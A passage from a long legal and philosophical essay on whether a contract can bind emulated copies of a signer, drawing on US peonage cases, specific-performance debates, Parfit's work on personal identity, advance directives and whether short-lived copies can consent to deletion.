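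The ban on peonage covers even people who agreed to serve. In *Clyatt v. United States* (1905), the Supreme Court explained that "voluntary" and "involuntary" describe only how peonage begins. One debtor may agree to work for his creditor and another may be forced to by law, but once neither can leave, their servitude is the same. A debtor who works off a loan is not a peon if he can quit at any time, even if he then faces a lawsuit for the money.

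Alabama tried to get around the ban on forced labor for debt by treating the debtor as a fraud. In December 1907 a Black farmhand named Alonzo Bailey agreed to work for the Riverside Company for a year at $12 a month. The company advanced him $15, which it would recover by withholding $1.25 a month. He worked through January and a few days of February, then left without repaying the advance.

Alabama had long punished workers who took an advance while intending to cheat the employer. Because intent was hard to prove, the legislature changed the law in 1903 so that leaving without just cause and without repaying the advance was itself enough evidence to convict. Alabama's courts also barred defendants from testifying about intentions they hadn't told anyone. The jury convicted Bailey, and the judge fined him 30 dollars plus costs. If he didn't pay, he had to do 136 days of hard labour, 20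 for the fine and 116 for the costs. At his contract wage, that much work was worth about 54 dollars.

Bailey's supporters, including the Black educator Booker T. Washington, took the case to the Supreme Court. Washington secretly helped to pay for it, according to the Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Bailey v. Alabama*. In 1911 the court struck down the part of the law that had convicted Bailey. Justice Hughes, in *Bailey v. Alabama*, pointed out that the only evidence of fraud was that Bailey had left and not paid. In practice, Alabama had made it a crime to quit while in debt. Everyone agreed that a state could not authorise the company to seize Bailey and hold him until he had worked off the 15 dollars, and Hughes saw no difference in holding him there by the threat of prison.

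Hughes also rejected the argument that Bailey's agreement to do the work made it lawful to compel him. If it did, any employer could defeat the Thirteenth Amendment by paying a small advance. The contract exposed Bailey to liability for the loss he caused by leaving, "but not to enforced labor".

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented, arguing that the threat of a lawsuit for damages also pressures people to keep their promises, and nobody calls that peonage. He reasoned that a fine only adds to this pressure, and that a state that may impose a fine may imprison people who do not pay it. He thought the state should prohibit unfair labour contracts, but saw no reason why it should not "throw its weight on the side of performance" when a contract was fair. He added that workers would get worse terms if employers could do nothing about a broken promise.

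Zatz, in *State Power and the Construction of Contractual Freedom*, thinks Holmes has a powerful point, because civil judgments are also backed by force. If a debtor does not pay, the sheriff eventually takes and sells his belongings. Zatz suggests that the majority could have drawn its line between property and the person, since the sheriff may take a debtor's couch but not touch his body. But he doubts this line too, because someone who has lost all his property must work or go hungry, and the police will stop him if he takes food or sleeps on someone else's land.

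The distinction between owing money and owing labor is still worth drawing. A man who owes 15 dollars can earn it from any employer who will hire him, and can quit that job too if the work is bad. Under Alabama's law, Bailey could avoid prison only by paying money he probably did not have or by going back to the Riverside Company. Holmes was right about the drawback of this freedom, though. The colonial servants who borrowed their fare to America could do so because they could not easily leave, and lending to a farmhand is riskier when he cannot be jailed for quitting.

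Holmes's reasoning also gives private masters only limited support. He defined peonage as service to a private master under bodily compulsion, and said that letting the state punish a broken contract was unrelated to letting an employer use force on a worker who wants to leave. He and Hughes disagreed about whether the state could imprison workers for breaking their contracts, but both would have ruled against Johnston if he had locked Mary Clark in his house.

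### Why one worker's right to quit protects the others

Florida passed a law like Alabama's in 1919, after the Bailey decision, and re-enacted it in 1941 and 1943. Under this law, an illiterate Black labourer named Pollock pleaded guilty, without a lawyer, to taking a $5 advance and failing to work it off. The judge fined him $100, and Pollock went to jail because he could not pay.

When the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Pollock v. Williams* (1944), it gave a reason that applies even if the worker consented. A worker's main defence against low pay, long hours or cruelty is that he can leave to work for someone else. If he cannot leave, he has no power to improve his conditions and his employer has no incentive to improve them. Conditions then get worse for everyone who competes with him for work, because free labourers who want higher wages are competing with someone who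 cannot ask for more.

Mill's letter about bound Chinese labourers supports the same argument, at least as Pérez Salazar reads it. The argument is useful against someone who insists that he knows what he is signing and wants to sign it, because other people have to live with the result. But it works only when many people sign such contracts, since one man who binds himself for life to a kindly master will not affect anybody's wages.

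The court did not treat peonage as only a Southern or only a racial problem. It cited a 1910 federal investigation that found probable cases in every state except Oklahoma and Connecticut, with the most complete system in Maine's lumber camps. Agents in Boston told recruits that the camps were a few miles from a town. The men then had to walk up to 70 miles into the forest, where they stayed all winter. When many left, the lumber companies persuaded the legislature to make leaving a crime.

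Pope's *Contract, Race, and Freedom of Labor in the Constitutional Law* proposes a general test, based on the reasoning in *Pollock*, under which workers would have whatever rights they need to have power against a harsh employer. The Supreme Court has not adopted this or any other test for labour rights under the Thirteenth Amendment, so the right to quit is much better established than any right to bargain for improvements while staying in the job.

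### What counts as compulsion

Few employers use guards to keep workers from leaving. *United States v. Kozminski* (1988), a U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned two men with intellectual disabilities who worked on a Michigan dairy farm seven days a week, often for 17 hours a day. The farmers at first paid them 15 dollars a week and later nothing. They fed and housed the men badly, hit them, kept them away from relatives and brought them back when they left. One of the farmers once threatened to have one of the men put in an institution. Prosecutors argued that the combined treatment had "brainwashed" the men into believing they had no choice but to stay.

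The trial judge had allowed the jury to consider any means of compulsion strong enough to make someone in the men's position believe he could not escape. The Supreme Court thought this too broad, and held that the criminal laws in the case covered only labour obtained by physical force, legal coercion or threats of either. It reasoned that a broader definition would make guilt depend on the victim's state of mind, and employers could not know in advance what was illegal. A victim's weaknesses still mattered, because a threat that would not frighten most adults might compel a vulnerable one. The court ordered a new trial and noted that the evidence of force and threats was enough to convict.

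Congress later extended federal criminal law beyond the narrower definition in *Kozminski*. The Trafficking Victims Protection Act of 2000 created a separate crime of forced labour, which now also covers threats of serious psychological, financial or reputational harm. But every employer can make leaving unpleasant, so legislators and courts still have to decide which kinds of unpleasantness turn a job into servitude.

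### Soldiers, sailors and apprentices

Some people could not quit even after 1865. Courts let the state force convicts to work and citizens to help maintain the roads. Soldiers who desert can still go to prison. In *Robertson v. Baldwin* (1897), the Supreme Court allowed the authorities to arrest merchant sailors who had deserted and return them to their ship. Congress abolished imprisonment for this in 1915.

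Holman had considered these cases in 1821 because they seemed to show that the law sometimes enforces a promise to serve. He argued that apprentices are children, who must obey their parents whether or not they have promised anything, and that the master holds the parents' authority until the child grows up. Soldiers and sailors, he said, serve for reasons of national policy, which a private employer cannot claim. On this view, none of the exceptions depends on the worker's signature. This is convincing for apprentices, convicts and wartime soldiers, but it was always weak for sailors on a merchant ship carrying timber for private profit.

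### Money instead of work

The rule that Holman relied on is older than the Thirteenth Amendment. English judges in the early nineteenth century refused to order specific performance of personal service mainly because they could not supervise the work. They began to talk about slavery only late in the century, according to Krawiec and Oman's *The Case for Specific Performance of Personal Service Contracts* (2025). Today, if an engineer leaves two years into a five-year contract, her employer can sue her for the cost of replacing her, but no judge will order her back to work. Most American workers do not risk even a lawsuit, because they have not promised to stay for any particular time.

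Employers do have another remedy. The singer Johanna Wagner had promised to perform at Benjamin Lumley's London theatre for three months and to sing nowhere else, but a rival offered her more money. In *Lumley v. Wagner* (1852), the judge said he could not make her sing for Lumley but ordered her not to sing for the rival.

An order not to work elsewhere can strongly pressure a worker to return to the original employer. Wagner could afford to go a season without singing, but a farmhand barred from working on any other farm may have to go back to the first one. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of the law, therefore advises against such an order if it would leave the worker without another reasonable way to earn a living.

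### Should the rule have exceptions?

Krawiec and Oman think judges should sometimes order people to do the work they promised. They would allow this only if money would not make up for the loss, the two sides had roughly equal bargaining power, and the worker had agreed to this remedy in writing. This would exclude a sandwich-shop cashier, whom the shop can easily replace, but might include a film star, a chief executive or a football coach.

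One example is the actress Jennifer Lawrence. Many actresses could have played the lead in the first *Hunger Games* film, but once it succeeded, the studio needed her for the sequels. If she had refused, no court could have calculated the studio's loss accurately, and an order keeping her out of other films would not have produced a sequel.

Krawiec and Oman do not expect most people to work under a court order. Suppose a coach's last year is worth 3 million dollars to his college and leaving is worth 5 million to him. If the college could hold him to the year, he would pay it between 3 and 5 million dollars to release him. He would still leave, but he and the college would set the price themselves, which they can do better than a judge. They also argue that employers would spend more on training people who could not quit afterwards. They point to the armed forces, which pay for expensive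 degrees because their students cannot simply resign.

The constitutional objection does not persuade them. Oman had argued in *Specific Performance and the Thirteenth Amendment* (2009) that "involuntary servitude" already had a fairly settled meaning by 1865. Northern courts and constitutions had developed it in response to slaveholders who brought slaves north and made them sign indentures. Whether servitude counted as involuntary depended on four things: whether the worker was free when she signed, whether the master used violence or otherwise dominated her, whether the term was short (Ohio's first constitution set a limit of one year), and whether the pay was fair. A well-paid singer with a lawyer and a six-month contract would meet all four criteria.

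Krawiec and Oman cite Mary Clark's case for the point about violence, but Holman also thought that a court order to serve would be degrading. He objected to private force because it would do what the courts themselves ought not to do. Krawiec and Oman can fairly reply that he was thinking of a housemaid under constant command for 20 years, and that a singer who owes one concert is in a different position. But then the case supports them only by analogy.

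Telman (2025), in *When Specific Performance of Personal Service Contracts Is the Right Remedy*, agrees that the flat rule against ordering people to perform these contracts is too strict. But he notes that defeating the constitutional argument achieves little, because no court has refused such an order on Thirteenth Amendment grounds alone. His own worry is that a singer ordered to perform may sing badly, and a judge can hardly decide whether Bruce Springsteen tried hard enough at a particular concert. Telman would therefore also allow the order where a court could be confident that the worker would do her best and the employer would not hinder her.

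Hanoch Dagan and Michael Heller defend the usual refusal by arguing that people need to be able to change their minds. As Krawiec and Oman describe their view, contracts are valuable because they help people make plans with others and so shape their own lives. The law should therefore let people bind themselves, but with the remedy that restricts their later selves least, which is normally money. Krawiec and Oman answer that having to pay can restrict people more than having to work. A musician who cancels one very expensive concert might rather spend an evening performing than go bankrupt.

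This answer works for the evening but is weaker for longer terms. It also suggests a better rule than Krawiec and Oman's, which is to let the worker choose between performing and paying, as present law already does. They would take away her power to leave at a price a court sets, so the employer could demand as much as her freedom was worth to her. With a rich coach, the dispute is only over who gets the extra 2 million dollars, but the employer could insist on the work from anyone who could not pay.

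### What international law adds

The Slavery Convention of 1926 defines slavery as the condition of a person over whom someone exercises "any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership". The definition contains nothing about how the condition began, so consent is no defence. It also does not require legal title, so a master who buys, sells and controls a person can be holding a slave even in a country where nobody can legally own one.

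The Forced Labour Convention of 1930 covers work that someone exacts "under the menace of any penalty" from a person who has not offered himself voluntarily, with exceptions for military service, prison labour and emergencies. A master might therefore argue that a worker who signed a contract offered himself voluntarily. A supplementary slavery convention of 1956 closed part of this gap by condemning debt bondage, including cases where the work does not reduce the debt or has no fixed limit.

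The European Court of Human Rights dealt with the argument about consent in *Chowdury and Others v. Greece* (2017). The case involved 42 Bangladeshi migrants who had picked strawberries in southern Greece without work permits. They had accepted the job for a promised 22 euros a day. They worked 12 hours a day under armed guards, and their employers withheld their wages, saying they would be paid only if they kept working. When a large group demanded their pay, a guard opened fire and wounded about 30 people.

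A Greek court had acquitted the employers of human trafficking, partly because the men could have left. The European court rejected that test. It held that a worker's initial consent does not settle whether his labour is forced, and that people do not offer themselves voluntarily when an employer exploits their vulnerability. It found that the men had done forced labour but were not in servitude, because they knew the work was seasonal and did not think their condition was permanent.

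Holman and the European judges both looked at workers' situations after they had signed, but protected them from different things. Clark's wish to leave was enough to end her service, even if Johnston had treated her well. The strawberry pickers also had a financial reason to stay, because leaving meant giving up months of wages they had already earned.

### Which parts of Ana's contract would survive?

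The table shows what would probably happen to each clause if Ana's copies counted as persons under American law and one of them asked a judge to release her.

| What the contract lets the firm do | Probable result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Own the copy | Void | The Thirteenth Amendment bans slavery even where the slave agreed |
| Sell her | Void | The firm has no ownership to pass on |
| Keep her working for ever | Void | Her service becomes involuntary when she objects |
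| Edit her | No defence if she objects | Even a patient who signed a form can refuse an operation |
| Delete her | No defence | A victim's consent does not generally excuse killing |

Very little of the contract would remain except the payment to Ana. The firm might sue to get its million dollars back, but judges often refuse to help either side of an illegal bargain. The firm could not present the copies as soldiers. They are not like apprentices either, because even a week-old copy has an adult's mind and does not need a guardian to choose for her.

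Ana herself might pass Oman's historical test, because she had a lawyer, good pay and a free choice. Her contract would not, because the copies have no pay and no release date, and they never negotiated anything. A firm that wanted a lawful contract would have to offer each copy a job. It could perhaps lend a copy the cost of her hardware and sue her for the balance if she left, but it could not keep her stored state until she had paid, because that would be peonage.

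A ruling that the contract is merely unenforceable would do little for a copy, because the firm can hold her without a court's help.

Johnston was in a similar position, since he already held Clark and only wanted the court not to intervene. Holman's ruling is therefore the part of American law that would help a copy most, because it would entitle her to an order for her release. Her owner might also go to prison under the Peonage Act or the forced labour law. But a copy couldn't walk out of the courthouse as Clark could, so the order would also have to cover her stored state and the hardware she needs.

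She would also have to get a message out. The men on the Michigan farm escaped because a hired herdsman worried about them and told the county. A court ruling did not always free people, even when they were held in bondage openly. Lighty notes that census-takers were still recording slaves in Indiana in 1840, 19 years after Holman's decision. If she were running on a private computer, no neighbour would see her, and an inspector who visited the building would see only machines.

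Copying makes Holman's rule easier to evade in another way. He presumed a servant was willing until she complained, which is reasonable when the same woman continues to work after complaining. If the firm replaced each copy who complained with a new one, as it could under Ten's renewable contract, a judge who followed Holman would have to presume the new copy was working voluntarily.

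## When a signer is copied, whose promise binds the copy?

An American judge would probably free a copy of Ana who asked to leave. But a worker whom no court will force to stay may still owe money for going, and she may still be breaking her word. Each of the 1,000 copies remembers reading the terms and signing. There are four possible answers to whether that promise is the copy's own:

- *The copy is Ana.* She signed, so she is bound as firmly as anyone who signs a contract.
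- *The copy continues Ana's mind.* She is bound to the degree that her memories, intentions and character still connect her with the woman who signed.
- *The copy is a new person.* She remembers a promise that somebody else made, and owes the firm nothing.
- *Ana signed on the copy's behalf.* She is bound if Ana had the authority to commit her, as an agent or a parent sometimes has.

### Is the copy Ana?

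Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person over time, and Chalmers describes three main kinds of theory. On a biological theory, a person survives only if her brain or body does, so no copy is Ana. On a psychological theory, she survives through the continuity of her memories and other mental states, which every copy has. On a closest-continuer theory, she survives as whichever later being is most closely related to her, which here is the Ana who went home. But if the scan had killed her and the firm had run a single copy, that copy would have been Ana on this theory and might have owed the firm a lifetime of work. A copy's obligations would then depend on whether the original Ana was still alive, which would be strange.

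In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers that Chalmers cites, 34% favoured a psychological view of personal identity and 17% a biological one. Other people are also divided. UC Santa Barbara's *When brain leaves body, does identity move?* describes a 2023 study by the psychologist John Protzko and colleagues, who found no agreement on whether a debt follows the mind or the body when the two are separated.

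Chalmers gives one argument against the view that a person can survive uploading and one for it. Against survival, suppose a scan leaves Dave unharmed and a computer runs his upload. It is natural to say that the biological Dave is still Dave, and keeps Dave's friends and possessions, while the digital one is a copy. If so, it is hard to see how destroying the biological brain could turn the copy into Dave. For survival, suppose engineers replace 1% of Dave's brain with equivalent circuits every month. Dave presumably survives each replacement, so after 100 months he is wholly artificial and still Dave. Replacing the brain faster, or all at once, should make no difference. Chalmers leans towards thinking that people could survive uploading, but Brenner (2024) doubts that copying someone's mental states to a computer could move the person there.

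Ana's scan left her alive, which makes it especially hard to say that a copy is Ana. The branching problem is another, logical obstacle. If two copies are both Ana, then they are the same person as each other, yet one may be asleep while the other is designing a bridge.

The firm could reply that Ana is now a single person in 1,001 places. The philosopher Derek Parfit considered a similar description of a person who divides in two. Or the firm could borrow the philosopher David Lewis's theory that when one person seems to divide, several people were there all along and shared everything until the split. Briggs and Nolan, in *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*, point out an odd consequence of this theory. Suppose six people are about to share a pie when one announces that doctors will divide her into 100 people next week. If 100 people are already sitting in her chair, anyone who wants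 to produce the most happiness should give her the whole pie.

On Lewis's theory, 1,001 people signed Ana's contract with one hand, so each copy is a signer. But none of them could have refused separately, and their number depended on how many copies the firm later made. They also could not tell which of them would go home, so for each of them, signing was like entering a lottery with one winner and 1,000 losers.

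### Can a promise bind someone to a degree?

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, concluded from cases of branching that identity is not what matters in survival. If Ana divided in two, neither resulting person would be identical to her, but she would have no reason to regard this as death, because each would continue her mental life. He thought two psychological relations matter instead. *Connectedness* consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an intention, and it comes in degrees. *Continuity* is an overlapping chain of these links. Parfit imagines people who reproduce by dividing, as amoebae do. The first of them, Eve, is strongly connected to the two people she becomes. She is also continuous with the fiftieth person down the line, but that person may share none of her distinctive memories, aims or traits.

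Parfit finds it plausible that both commitments and guilt weaken as psychological connectedness weakens. A 90-year-old Nobel Peace Prize winner who confesses that he injured a policeman in a brawl at 20 may no longer deserve punishment. By this reasoning, a copy of Ana is bound most firmly on her first morning and less each year. After 20 years of doing work Ana never did, among people Ana never met, the copy may owe very little, though the firm could replace her with a fresh copy at any time.

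Some followers of Kant reply to Parfit that, whatever the truth about identity, people have practical grounds for treating their later selves as themselves when they deliberate. Anomaly (2008) criticises this reply in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*. Even if the reply is right about a human being planning one life, it is less convincing about Ana, who went home and will not live the copies' lives.

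Some copies might not remember the promise. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, imagines an AI person named Shriya who promises in July to give lectures in China, dies, and is restored from a backup made in March. He thinks the restored Shriya should perhaps keep the promise, but perhaps not if the backup were five years old. He also gives her an argument for denying guilt for any crimes committed in July. If someone had started the backup in a second body in March, that copy would not have been responsible for what the other Shriya did afterwards. By the same argument, Ana's copies are not bound by anything she agrees to after the scan, such as a clause the firm pays her to add a week later.

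A promise that binds by degrees is also hard to enforce unless what is owed is money, because the firm can write off 60% of a debt but cannot hold 40% of a worker. Donald Regan imagines a man who committed embezzlement and assault, and who has since become honest but is still violent. Regan would punish him only for the assault. Ten objects that if becoming honest makes him a new person, jailing him for the assault would also jail an innocent man.

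### The Russian nobleman

*Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) gives the best-known case of someone trying to bind a later self. A young Russian socialist will inherit vast estates in several years and wants to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it. He makes her promise never to agree, even if he asks, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he asks her to revoke the document. Parfit thinks she could reasonably feel that she owes her loyalty to the young man she married, and that her husband cannot release her from a promise she made to someone else.

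Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that this reasoning also undermines the gift. Parfit doubts that anyone can make promises on behalf of later selves, because people can bind only themselves. But the young man is giving away land that his later self would inherit. If the middle-aged man is too different to release the wife from her promise, he is also too different for the young man to give away his land. Beck adds that the wife has probably changed as much in 20 years, so her promise and her marriage vows may have lapsed too.

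The firm has the same difficulty. It could say that the copy cannot cancel the deal because Ana made it and the copy is only her successor. But the more the firm treats Ana and the copy as different people, the less right Ana had to commit the copy. The firm is also less sympathetic than the wife, who gives up a share in a fortune by keeping her word.

### Advance directives and Ulysses contracts

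Doctors already face a version of this problem with advance directives, in which a competent person states how doctors should treat her if she can no longer decide for herself. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a patient with Alzheimer's disease who seemed to enjoy her days. He supposed that she had earlier asked doctors not to treat any other life-threatening illness once she had dementia. He thought they should obey, because the directive expressed her view of what made her life as a whole a good one, and this mattered more than the pleasure she would get from living longer.

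Rebecca Dresser, an American scholar of law and medical ethics, replied in 1995 that doctors should attend to the interests of the patient in front of them. People who sign directives often know little about living with dementia, and many never had a grand plan for their lives. She also used Parfit's argument. If dementia has destroyed most of the psychological connections between the earlier woman and the later one, it is unclear why the earlier woman should decide the later one's fate.

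Dresser's point about ignorance applies to Ana, who had never been an emulation when she signed. But even Dworkin's view would not bind a copy of Ana, because the copy can judge her life as a whole as well as Ana can. Dworkin gave Margo's earlier decision authority because she could no longer make that judgment, and he accepted that people who can still make it are free to change their minds.

In a Ulysses contract, a person asks others to hold her to her present wish even if she later protests. The name comes from Homer's Ulysses, or Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could safely hear the Sirens. A woman with bipolar disorder might ask her doctors, while she is well, to admit her to hospital if she stops sleeping and starts giving away her savings. Frederick's weak-willed servant, who wants a master to stop him from quitting, asks for something similar.

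Parfit describes a smoker who makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs. The friend may refuse him because addiction impairs his judgement. Parfit says most of us think that, without such impairment, the person who received a promise can always release the person who made it. If a general orders his troops to attack at dawn and ignore any later order, but then tells them to retreat, they should retreat.

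Clouded judgement alone does not justify such a contract, because whoever holds the person could treat every objection as a symptom. The contracts that seem acceptable also serve the bound person's own ends. The woman wants to keep her savings, and the hospital does not get them. These contracts can also be reviewed. The sailors untied Odysseus when the danger had passed, and the woman can challenge her detention, go home when she recovers and rewrite her instructions before the next episode. But Ana's firm profits from every day it holds a copy, and the contract gives the copy no chance to reconsider.

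Uploading would make a new kind of review possible. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that earlier saved states of a mind could approve or veto later changes to it after seeing the effects. Similarly, someone could restart Ana's template, show her a copy's working life and ask whether this was what she meant to agree to. But if the firm controlled the template, it could keep restarting her until she gave the answer it wanted.

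### Could Ana sign for her copies?

An agent needs authority from the person she represents, and someone who does not exist yet cannot give it. Similarly, under company law, if founders sign a lease before registering their company, the company generally owes no rent unless it later adopts the lease. A copy of Ana could adopt her contract in the same way, but the firm would have to ask the copy and accept a refusal.

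Parents can act for a child without being appointed, but they hold that power for the child's benefit, and a copy is already an adult. In his draft *Strange Intelligence* (2026), Schwitzgebel describes someone who loves science, hates housework and duplicates herself so that the duplicate can be a miserable homemaker. He thinks the duplicate seems to deserve rights similar to the original's, including the chance of an independent life.

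Parfit mentions the idea that children inherit their parents' commitments, though he says most of us reject it. Where the law passes debts to heirs, they can usually limit what they pay to what they inherit, and Ana's copies inherit nothing.

### One debt or 1,000?

Suppose Ana also had a $200,000 mortgage before the scan. If every copy owes whatever Ana owed, the bank can now collect about $200 million on one loan. It would be more sensible to treat the mortgage as a single shared debt, so that a payment by any of them reduces it for all of them.

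In *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, Gurney and Morstatter (2026) used simple software agents to simulate three sets of rules for copies. Sixteen providers and their copies planned routes for eight customers. Depending on the rules, a copy was an independent supplier with its own duties and pay, licensed capacity whose earnings went to the original's owner, or a successor. Successors inherited the original's standing commitment but not its money, and each task created one duty shared by the original and its copies, which any of them could discharge. The agents did all 64 tasks identically under each set of rules, so the computation did not determine who owed what. No task failed, so the simulation did not test what happens when nobody performs a shared duty.

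If Ana had promised to design one bridge, a single copy could design it and free the rest. But the firm will say it bought 1,000 lifetimes of work. Ana could promise only her own lifetime, unless she had the right to promise other people's.

A refusal raises the opposite problem. If all the copies are one person, and her most recent word on consent counts, as Kinsella and Judge Holman held, then one copy's refusal at noon would release all 1,000, and another's agreement at one o'clock would bind them again. This is absurd, so each copy has to speak for herself, even if they are all Ana in some sense. Still, if one copy wants to leave after working for a month under the same conditions as the others, the firm has good reason to think that many of them do too.

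### Who got the million dollars?

Schwitzgebel suggests that a new duplicate should probably get half of the original's money. *Re: Uploading (Who is Who?)*, a post to an early internet mailing list about future technology called the Extropians, proposes dividing possessions equitably among copies and renegotiating contracts such as marriage. If Ana and her 1,000 copies split the fee equally, each would get about 999 dollars, enough to run a copy for twelve days at 80 dollars a day. Ana would hardly have signed for 999 dollars, so the deal was attractive to her only because the copies would not share the money.

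Ana's promise could bind a copy only if the copy is Ana or continues her mind. On most versions of these views, the copy does not share in what Ana gains after the scan, so paying her does not pay the copies, although the firm might say it does. Psychological continuity connects the Ana who signed with each copy and with the Ana who went home. It does not connect the Ana at home with a copy, because neither remembers or anticipates anything in the other's life after the scan. If Ana spends the fee on a holiday, the copies do not have a holiday. Lewis's theory leads to the same result, because the people who shared Ana's life until the scan are separate afterwards, and only one of them has the money.

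Ana's gains would fully count as a copy's gains only if Ana and all her copies were one person in 1,001 places. But then the copy would also own Ana's bank account, and the firm would have to let the copy use it. Mill's objection would also apply in full, because Ana would have sold herself.

The firm has a better case if Ana spent the money before the scan. The copy would then remember the holiday as if she had taken it. She would also benefit if Ana had paid for a cure for her sick child, because the copy would love the child as much as Ana does. She might think the bargain was worth it and choose to honour it. But if she later changed her mind, the firm would have no better right to hold her than Block's rich man has to hold the father.

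## Can a short-lived copy agree in advance to be deleted?

A copy who feels bound by Ana's promise to work may still ask whether the promise obliges her to accept deletion when the work is finished. For a short-lived copy, deletion is most of what she agrees to, since the work may take only an hour or two.

### Why an employer would want such copies

Hanson expects emulations to routinely make spurs, which are copies of themselves that start at the beginning of the workday, do a task, and end or retire by the close of the day. The main reason is cost, which Hanson estimates spurs cut by a factor of two or three. He supposes that emulations work perhaps 12 hours of each day they experience, so a permanent worker needs 24 hours of hardware time to do 12 hours' work, while a copy that runs only while it works needs half as much. However, the worker learns nothing lasting from the task.

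Bostrom describes a similar practice in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014, pp. 168–169). The employer erases the tired worker at the end of each day and starts again the next morning from a stored state that is rested, loyal and carefully vetted. This could work for a customer service agent, who may need to remember new information for only twenty minutes, but not for someone writing a book, who would never remember yesterday's pages. The restart would also remove any discontent that had built up during the day.

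Some copies would be short-lived to protect secrets. Hanson suggests using them for counselling and audits, and Bostrom and Shulman imagine a digital inspector that searches a private computer, reports any crime and then discards its memories of the search. Such an inspector might be the only outsider who could find Ana's copies. It wouldn't have to be deleted, though, since it could forget the search and keep running.

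### A lost afternoon or a death?

Hanson says emulations would see the end of a spur as choosing not to remember part of their own lives. He compares it to going to a party after taking a drug that will stop you from remembering the party. Similarly, hospital patients under the sedative midazolam may talk to the doctor during a procedure and remember nothing afterwards, but nobody thinks the person who talked has died.

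But the patient who talked to the doctor is also the one who gets dressed and goes home, and she could finish a sentence she was in the middle of when the procedure ended. When a firm deletes a copy at noon, the template continues from where she was at ten, and nobody continues from where she was at noon. A drug with the same effect would have to return the whole brain to its state before the party, and it is much less obvious that the partygoer would survive that.

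Parfit gives the forgetting view better support. In *Reasons and Persons*, he imagines that a machine has sent a replica of him to Mars but damaged his heart, so that he will die on Earth within days. Most people would find this almost as bad as ordinary death. Parfit thinks it is about as good as ordinary survival, because someone with his memories, character and plans will go on living. He accepts that it would be much worse if the replica had split off forty years earlier, but thinks a gap of ten minutes or ten days hardly matters. On this view, a two-hour copy of Ana loses very little when it is deleted.

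Scott Aaronson reaches a similar conclusion in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). He argues that if other copies exist, someone can always restore the deleted one, so deleting it seems "at worst like property damage". He suspects that physics may forbid such backups of a biological brain, in which case a human death would be different from deleting a copy.

Bradley and Saad take the opposite view of Emma, the emulation they imagine a company building from many people's scans. They argue that the company plausibly kills many distinct people when it deletes copies of Emma, because it leaves no remnant of them. They allow that a person might survive splitting in two or losing her memories, but deletion is more complete than either. They add that if death is bad because of the good things it takes away, Emma's could be worse than a human's, since she might otherwise have lived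 indefinitely.

Bostrom argues that two brains in identical states have two experiences, not one shared between them. If he is right, a copy in pain adds to the total pain even when another copy feels exactly the same, which would be a good reason not to mistreat identical copies. But this does not settle whether painlessly deleting a copy before she has had any experience that the others lack is as bad as killing someone. Parfit could agree that there are two experiences and still say that what matters in survival continues.

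### How far the copy has diverged

In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, Schwitzgebel suggests that death may be a matter of degree. He imagines Shriya, an AI person who dies in a parachuting accident and wakes from a five-month-old backup. She has to retake her knitting course, and her loss resembles amnesia. If the backup were ten years old, she would have lost much more. If it dated from when she was five, the child who woke would probably grow into someone very different, and the accident would be much more like an ordinary death.

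This scale makes sense for memories, but a copy's interests can change much faster. A second after the split, the copy and the emulation she came from have almost identical memories, but only the copy is going to be deleted at noon. The copy may still care about Ana's family and projects, and be glad that the other emulation will look after them. But if she wants to see the evening herself, the other emulation cannot do that for her.

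A law based on divergence would also need a cut-off. In *Superintelligence 18*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, one participant suggests treating all the copies of a person as a single legal unit, which could decide for itself when to end a member. Another replies that the law would then need to set the point at which a member becomes free to leave and can no longer be killed. An employer could keep every copy from reaching that point by restarting her before then.

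The first participant suggests adding the memories of an unwanted copy to those of a similar one. If this worked, the surviving emulation would remember the two hours, including any fear of being deleted. That would prevent most of the copy's loss. The emulation who keeps agreeing to make copies would also learn from experience what she is agreeing to, which she otherwise never could. But merging two minds would probably require a better understanding of the brain than Hanson assumes.

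Archiving is simpler, because the firm only has to save the copy's final state. Another participant says people might come to see an important difference between saying "he's dead" and "he's not running" about a program. The two are different if somebody will restart the copy, but a copy who is never restarted has lost as much as if the firm had deleted her.

The forgetting view fails if no other version of her exists. Suppose the firm deletes the template and every other emulation of Ana at eleven, while the copy is working. The copy is unchanged, but ending her at noon would now destroy everything that any emulation of Ana had learned since the scan. Schwitzgebel thinks that secretly deleting Shriya's backup wrongs her, even if she never needs it, because it puts her at risk. He also thinks firefighters should probably rescue two ordinary humans before two AI neighbours with seven-month-old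 backups. This suggests that a backup makes a death less bad, but it doesn't imply that the firefighters may let the neighbours die when they could save everyone.

### Would the copies resist?

Hanson does not expect short-lived copies to resist deletion, partly because employers would choose emulations who do not mind ending. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review by the science journalist Ronald Bailey, quotes Hanson's remark that deleting a copy made a few hours ago would usually be "a rather small loss". Bailey disagrees. He thinks resistance could be a huge source of conflict, since every copy would be fully aware and have its own identity. In *Ronald Bailey and Robin Hanson Talk Robot Overlords at Cato*, Bailey says he concentrated on the same question when he commented on Hanson's book at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

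Hanson suggests in his book that emulations might mock humans for being squeamish about these endings. Bailey concedes that copies that rebelled would have little chance, because their makers would give them only as much energy and computing time as their task required.

That concession weakens any evidence that could later support Hanson. If short-lived copies did not resist deletion, it might be because they did not mind, or because they had neither the time nor the means to do anything else. To find out which, an employer would have to ask them shortly before deletion and offer them an alternative.

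Hanson says that spurs may retire instead of ending. He also expects that emulations will usually have a right to suicide, but that is different from a duty to end one's life at a set time.

### Consent that has to last

Consent does not generally excuse killing, but German law sets a lighter sentence, of at most five years, for killing a person at their earnest request. In 2001, Armin Meiwes killed and partly ate a man who had answered his internet advertisement. The courts refused him the lighter sentence because he had acted for his own satisfaction. A firm that deletes a copy to free its hardware also acts for its own ends, though its motive is more ordinary.

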